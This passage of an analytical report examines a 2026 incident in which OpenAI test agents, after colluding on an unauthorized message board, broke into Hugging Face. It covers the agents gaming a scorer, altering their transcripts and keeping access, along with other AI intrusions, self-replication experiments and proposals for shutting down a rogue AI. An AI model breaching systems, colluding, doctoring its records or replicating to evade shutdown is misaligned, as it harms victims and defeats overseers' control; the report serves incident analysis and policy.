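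Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Outsiders could not have made up for it, because all the warnings were inside OpenAI's network. A security company such as CrowdStrike or Microsoft might have recognized the attack once it reached a customer, but it could not have seen the 27 June alert unless OpenAI shared it.

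OpenAI also reported that the safeguards on its public products would have recognized the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is encouraging for users of those products, but it makes the decision to test without the safeguards look worse. A developer needs to measure what a model can do at its best, and a filter that blocks hacking would spoil that measurement. But the developer could still use a monitor that lets the agent work inside the test environment and stops it when it tries to leave.

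### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work at its offices for a total of six days and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, had described much the same activity as the work of "the agent".

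The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had concluded from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. They had already found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. According to OpenAI, the scorer didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores.

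Some agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. Only OpenAI had a record of this reasoning. A victim can see what an agent did to its machines but usually has to guess the agent's purpose, which affects what the agent is likely to attack next.

Even OpenAI's records weren't completely reliable. The agents researched how to alter their own transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands as different ones. The changes were all small, and the agents made them to fool a test rather than an investigator. But investigators of a future incident would need records that the agent couldn't reach, such as network logs on a separate system.

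OpenAI chose which dates the review covered, excluded its own investigation and repair plans, and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. They acknowledge that wanting to encourage other companies to invite reviewers affected some of their judgements about the text. They also had to rely heavily on AI to read the material, and they say the AI was often unreliable.

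Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It doesn't cover when OpenAI's staff first understood the problem, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of that. One critic wanted OpenAI to give a neutral body the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers conduct or at least review the most serious investigations.

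### Other intrusions and how long they took to come out

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was itself the victim, since Medicare is a government scheme, but nobody told it until 10 September, 84 days later.

Evidence can be lost during a delay of that length, even if the intrusion did no harm. If, for example, the portal kept its access logs for 60 days, then by 10 September the only detailed record of the agent's actions would belong to whoever had been running it. Australian officials would have to rely on that party's account of what the agent had read.

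Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Three of its Claude models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had carried out intrusions in May.

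| Case | When it happened | When it came out | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, when Hugging Face learned whose agents they were | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, when the government was told | 84 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July, in a public disclosure | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's tests | May | September, in a public confirmation | 3 to 5 months |

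These times aren't fully comparable because a company can warn a victim privately long before it tells the public. The figures for Anthropic and Google are therefore upper limits on how long their victims waited. Still, the shortest time was in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had caught the intruder itself and announced it. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and enough computing power to analyze the attack. A small business would be more likely to depend on the developer to learn that it had been attacked.

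A different kind of defender, the maintainer of an open-source project, rejected malicious code in runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and this check works whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has described incidents involving the institute and Irregular, a company that also tests AI models, as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

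Human review is a weaker defence when an agent can try many projects at once. Suppose each maintainer has a 95% chance of recognizing a malicious change. If an agent submits changes to 50 projects and the maintainers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject the changes is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Maintainers could improve their chances by warning each other after the first attempt, as antivirus companies do when they share the signature of new malware.

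These known cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Public cases tend to be those that a victim noticed or a developer decided to report, and an agent that broke into a company without leaving an obvious trace would be in neither group.

The cases also provide little evidence about an AI that is trying to survive. OpenAI's agents kept their access to some systems for days and left behind material that later agents used to get back in, but they did so to finish their tests, and each agent stopped when its run ended. If an agent had copied itself to rented servers before anyone noticed, defenders would have had a much harder job, because OpenAI could not have stopped the attack by shutting down its own models.

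### When people give the orders

Anthropic's best-known case, from 2025, belongs in a different category because the AI agents were doing what their users wanted. That September, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations at once. AI carried out roughly 80 to 90% of the operation.

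Anthropic was in much the same position as Microsoft was when criminals abused Microsoft's signing service. Anthropic could see how the attackers were using its product and could close their accounts. But hackers can then open new accounts, move to another company's model, or run a model on their own computers, where no developer is watching.

OpenAI's agents had no such people behind them in July, so shutting down the models was enough to end the attack. But while Anthropic could present its discovery as a success for its security team, OpenAI had to report that it had lost control of its own product. Companies have more reason to delay an announcement like OpenAI's.

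### How governments responded

The US authorities learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the company itself. Satter and colleagues report that the FBI declined to comment. When OpenAI admitted responsibility, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

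Schneier asked on 3 August why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control after a student, Robert Morris, released it in 1988. The comparison is weaker on intent, because Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off it. The Act's main offences require intent, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

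Prosecutors could argue that the alerts of 27 June and 5 July should have made OpenAI stop the tests, but ignoring a warning is closer to recklessness or negligence than to intent. A victim such as Hugging Face might do better with a civil claim for negligence, which doesn't require intent. It would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the victim's losses. OpenAI's own report would be useful evidence.

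Schneier also suggested that the attack would have become an international crisis if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. He is probably right, and the practical problem would have been worse. Hugging Face could still have cut off the agents' access, but it would have relied on a company beyond the reach of American courts to search its own records, admit what it found and switch the models off.

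OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and when staff must report an agent that gets around its controls. Its new procedure will also cover notifying affected parties "where appropriate". OpenAI will still decide when a warning is appropriate, even though it may be the only party that knows about the incident.

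## Could private defenders stop a rogue AI, and who would decide?

A rogue AI is one that pursues goals its developer and operator didn't authorize and resists or escapes their control. Private companies could probably stop a rogue AI that was still running on its developer's servers. They could hold back one that rented computers elsewhere, but might never find every copy of one that ran on hidden machines. In the United States, the companies would mostly decide for themselves when to act, because the main proposals for an emergency shutdown power had not become law by November 2026.

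### Where the AI is running

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. If the only copies are on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the AI by shutting down those servers. Even this can take time, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

An agent can also rent a server from a cloud company and work from there. The server may run only a small program that sends each question to the model, which the developer still runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used another company's machine as a base in this way, so OpenAI could end the attack without controlling that machine.

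If an AI agent has copied its weights to a rented server, the developer can't shut down that copy, but the cloud company can. An AI is hardest to stop when its copied weights run on machines that no cloud company monitors, such as hacked office servers or computers whose owners want to help it. Defenders would then have to find each machine separately.

A small model is easier to hide than a large one. Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre chip and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in about seven minutes. The most capable models probably need many chips working together, so there are fewer places to hide them.

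### What each company can see and switch off

The table uses times from earlier cases where available. Most of those cases involved human criminals, so the times are only a guide.

| Who | What it can see | What it can switch off | On what authority | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | What its models do on its own servers | Its models and its customers' accounts | Ownership and its terms of service | OpenAI took ten days to stop every version it has reported |
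| A cloud company | Who rents a server, how hard it works and where its traffic goes | The server and the account | Its terms of service or a court order | Between six minutes and three hours in the fastest Trickbot cases |
| A chipmaker | Who bought its chips | Usually nothing after the sale, though it can refuse to sell more | Sales contracts and export law | Too slowly for an emergency |
| A domain registry | Which names exist and where they point | A domain | A court order or its own rules on abuse | Two days for Waledac |
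| A network carrier | The source, destination and volume of traffic | The route to an address | Its own network rules or a court order | Fast, once it has the address |
| A software vendor | Telemetry from customers' machines | Malicious programs on those machines | The customers' agreement | Three hours for FoxBlade |
| A payment firm | Who pays whom, and how much | Accounts and card payments | Its terms of service or sanctions law | Fast for an account, but some cryptocurrency payments pass through no company |
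| The victim | What happens on its own network | Its own machines and passwords | Ownership | Two days for Hugging Face |

Cloud companies are in the best position to stop an AI that rents servers, but they would have trouble recognizing it. A rogue model uses the same chips in much the same way as a legitimate AI business, and cloud companies don't normally read their customers' files. They would need a lead from someone else, such as a victim who reports an address or a payment firm that reports a stolen credit card.

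The developer could also give antivirus companies a digital fingerprint of the AI's weights, so that their software could look for the file on millions of customers' machines. An AI could defeat a simple fingerprint by changing a few weights, so the companies would also have to look for other signs, such as a large unexplained transfer followed by heavy use of the machine's chips.

### What experiments show about self-replication

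Researchers have been testing whether AI models can copy themselves without help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) defines success as a separate, running copy with the same functions, on a device the AI can already reach. RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the necessary skills separately, including obtaining computers and copying model weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

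*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that combined hacking and copying. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told AI agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model giving the commands | Model it copied | Successful runs |
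| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Claude and GPT copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next target. Nobody intervened after the first instruction.

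These results show that the steps can work together, but the researchers made each step easy. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. The agents were also following instructions, so the experiment did not test whether an AI would decide to copy itself.

Whether copies would multiply in a real attack depends partly on how quickly defenders remove them. The three steps took about 54 minutes each. If every attempt takes that long and one in three succeeds, a copy needs an average of three attempts, or 2 hours 41 minutes, to produce another. If defenders usually removed copies sooner than that, the number of copies would shrink. Against better-protected machines, the success rate might be 1%, and a copy would then need an average of 100 attempts, or nearly four days. Copies that attacked several machines at once would leave defenders less time.

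Anthropic and OpenAI now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. Both companies still study it, but neither treats the ability alone as a reason to delay a model.

### Two hundred rented servers a day

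Suppose rogue agents start 200 rented servers a day. By Little's law, the average number running at once is 200 multiplied by the average server's lifetime in days. If each server stays up for six hours, or a quarter of a day, about 50 are running at any time. If defenders need a court order for each one and the order takes six days, about 1,200 are running.

The wait for the first court order would matter less if that order also covered servers the agents rented later. Microsoft's court orders against Trickbot and state hackers worked roughly this way. If cloud companies then took three hours to act on each new address, the number would fall to 25 once they had cleared the backlog.

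Payment firms could reduce the other number, the 200 new servers a day. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, 50 servers cost $2,400 a day and 1,200 cost $57,600. An AI would have to earn or steal that money and pay cloud companies, most of which ask for a card or a bank account. Blocking those cards and accounts could leave the agents unable to rent new servers.

Several parts of a civil seizure would work against a rogue AI. Investigators could map its servers, and a judge could easily find that the harm was irreparable. Cloud companies in the United States would obey a court order whether their customer was a person or a program, but those in other countries could still refuse.

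The lawsuit might lack a defendant, though, because American law doesn't treat an AI as a person that anyone can sue. Microsoft's John Does were real people, but an AI might have opened the accounts itself with stolen identities. A company could sue the AI's developer, but the developer might already be cooperating or might fight the order in court. Judges might find a way around the problem, but it would be better to find one before an emergency.

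Seizing domains would also achieve less, because a copied model can keep working without a command server. Air and colleagues point out that defenders have to disable every copy. A sinkhole would help only if the copies used a domain to find each other or exchange messages.

### Could anyone shut down the internet instead?

If the AI had spread too widely to remove server by server, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organization RAND, examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens the survival of the government or of large numbers of people.

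The most practical way to disrupt the whole internet might be through its directory of domain names. Twelve organizations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of that directory. But if those servers went offline, most lookups would probably keep working for about a day because other servers keep copies of the records. An AI could also use numerical addresses instead of names.

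Large network carriers could instead stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. Nearly all the biggest carriers would have to act together, and many are outside the United States. Officials could also try to disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic. There are more than 1,000, though Vermeer thinks disabling the largest 10 to 20 and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. All these measures would slow the AI's spread but not remove the AI, and people would have to hunt for the remaining copies without the internet.

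Vermeer's other options are worse or more speculative. High-altitude nuclear explosions could damage electronics, but covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 of them, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack. Defenders might also release programs that spread by themselves and delete the rogue AI or use up its computing power. A private company that did this would be breaking into other people's computers, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids, and its program could get out of control too.

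Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would likely be critical to any strategy. Private companies control many of those measures, so their decisions in the first hours would probably matter more than a government's decision to shut down the internet a week later.

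### Should companies decide for themselves?

The best argument for letting companies act on their own judgment is speed. Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission to cut off the agents in its network, and asking for it would only have given the agents more time. Companies also have information the government would need. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants noted that the government would depend on network owners for information about the AI's behaviour, and might need AI companies to help analyze it.

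A cloud company can also close accounts in Finland and India on the same afternoon, under the same terms of service. If an AI fooled one official or company, others could still act.

The developer's conflict of interest is the most serious objection. The developer knows its own model best, but it probably also has the most to lose from admitting that the model is out of control, because shutting down a flagship product would cost it revenue and customers. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a particular reason to hope that a warning is a false alarm. OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings before the Hugging Face attack and allowed testing to continue.

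Lawsuits give AI developers a reason to prevent attacks by their agents, but could also make them slower to report attacks and less open about them. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A law could encourage disclosure by lowering penalties for companies that warn victims promptly.

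Rival companies may also disagree about whether a danger is real. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run clouds and also develop AI, so one of them could have to decide whether to disconnect a competitor's model. Even honest companies make mistakes. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless system dangerous, and any of them can shut it down. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one shuts it down by mistake is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

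A mistaken shutdown could harm many people, as the No-IP seizure did when it cut off millions of innocent subdomains. Hospitals, banks and defenders may all rely on the model in question. Hugging Face, for example, used an AI system to sort its security alerts. If the model behind such a system had to be shut down, its users would lose part of their defence during the attack. Cutting off one agent or account is therefore better than stopping a whole model, as long as that is enough.

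### Could an AI play its opponents off against each other?

A rogue AI might try to set companies and agencies against each other. It could plant evidence blaming a foreign government, or send a cloud company a forged police request to leave a server running. This is a hypothesis, and none of the publicly documented incidents of 2026 shows an AI doing it.

The RAND exercises suggest that the tactic could do a lot of damage. Participants who thought China was responsible wanted to prepare for a military confrontation around Taiwan. Those who blamed a rogue AI wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw these responses as incompatible, so a convincing false trail could have led them to confront the country whose help they needed. The evidence is indirect, because participants played roles in a two-hour game and the imaginary AI never communicated with them.

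There is some evidence that AI agents can mislead investigators. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands, though they did it to fool a test's scorer. Defenders can also interfere with each other without an AI causing it, as Microsoft and Cyber Command may have done in the Trickbot case.

Having many independent defenders helps more with detecting a rogue AI than with removing it. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of deceiving each of ten companies, independently of the rest. The chance that it deceives all ten is about one in ten million, so at least one company will almost certainly notice the danger. But the chance that it deceives none of them is only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so if all ten have to act to remove every copy, some copies will usually survive. And if the companies all use the same AI model to analyze the evidence, one trick could fool most of them at once.

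Companies could limit the damage by agreeing in advance on steps that make sense whoever is responsible. The RAND participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A company could also confirm any request to stop a shutdown by calling a known official on a separate line.

### Who gets the strongest defensive models

Defenders will probably need advanced AI to keep up with an AI attacker, and at present its developers and the US government largely decide who gets it. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that some AI companies have held back their most advanced models to give key partners time to fix vulnerabilities first. This gives important defenders a head start over criminals. But a small hospital or a volunteer software project is less likely to be a key partner than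 a large bank, even if its software has the same flaws.

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national-security grounds, according to CNA, and later lifted the order. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. While foreign access is limited, a European security team could lose a tool that American teams still have, even if both are fighting the same AI.

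Gold Eagle, a US government programme launched on 14 July 2026, tries to spread the benefits more widely. It uses advanced AI to help find software flaws, then checks and ranks them and coordinates repairs. MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says* reports that the programme will send information about threats and repairs to defenders in government and private companies. Defenders can therefore benefit from a model's findings without having the model itself.

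Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains, and the programme doesn't order companies to fix anything. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Protecting that data matters a great deal because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to a rogue AI.

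Gold Eagle can make it harder for an AI to break into new machines, but it doesn't provide emergency help to a company that already has an intruder. Such a company may need a model with fewer restrictions, as Hugging Face did. Developers that vet security teams in advance for access to such models should include teams at small firms and abroad.

### Who could order a shutdown

California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has the most detailed proposals. Its current law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says this covers only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has become real. That probably excludes an attack like the one on Hugging Face. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to strengthen the law.

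Anthropic replied on 15 October that the government should be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan. Independent evaluators would tell the state's attorney general about risks, and the attorney general could go to court if a catastrophe seemed likely in the near term. The judge could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later and didn't support such court orders.

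A judge would be a good check on officials who wanted to punish a company for other reasons. Anthropic's plan suits a model that has not been released yet, because the judge has time to hear both sides. The plan would be much less useful against agents already renting 200 servers a day.

The state agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, favours a faster power that would let state officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

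The developer would still have to act first. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the state would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't contain a grave danger. Developers would prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, and independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

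The agreed plans may be the most valuable part, because they would help even if no official gave an order. A plan could name the people who can stop a test at any hour and list every place where the model runs. If copies can spread in less than three hours, 24 hours is too long to wait for a report, so the plan should also require an immediate call to likely victims and cloud companies.

Anthropic agrees that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly, but it warned Newsom that a law focused only on shutdowns could create a false sense of security. It prefers narrower measures, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. These would cause less collateral damage and are probably the right first step. But they would fail if many agents exchanged messages and replaced each other, as OpenAI's did, so the developer would still need a way to stop everything.

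Outside evaluators could make the state less dependent on what the developer tells it, but they have a conflict of interest if the developer hires them. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Anthropic proposes that companies pay into a state-run fund instead of paying auditors directly, and the California report suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies. Either change would help, but evaluators would still need the company's cooperation to get access to its models.

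| Proposal | Who decides | When it would help most | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court order, as Anthropic proposed | A judge, at the attorney general's request | Before a model's release | Too slow for an AI that is already spreading |
| Emergency order, as California's report proposed | State officials, with a court review afterwards | When a developer refuses to act | A mistaken order does harm before a judge hears the case |
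| Agreed shutdown plan | The developer, with its cloud providers | In the first hours | The developer may not want to use it |
| Outside evaluators | Someone else, using their findings | Before an emergency | They depend on access to the developer's models |
| International incident channel | Each government for itself | When servers or victims are abroad | A warning may arrive late or meet with disbelief |

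None of the California proposals is binding without new legislation, and state lawmakers were due to return on 7 December. Members of Congress have put forward similar ideas. In July, House members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let US officials order a shutdown. Senators discussed a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to contest a block in federal court, but that proposal hadn't moved forward by late October.

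A federal law would cover more developers than a Californian one, but neither could force a company in China to stop its model or a host in Russia to disconnect a server. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers, governments and national AI safety institutes coordinate better across borders. Governments could use an incident channel to share server addresses and a fingerprint of the model's weights within minutes, if officials on both sides had already agreed what proof to accept. A government could also use the channel to say that an AI it didn't control had carried out an attack from its territory, though the other side might reasonably ask for evidence.

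The California report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable. A state order can compel the developer to help identify them, but it can't make the developer switch off a machine it doesn't control. Somebody would have to find the machine and persuade its owner, its hosting company or the local police to disconnect it.
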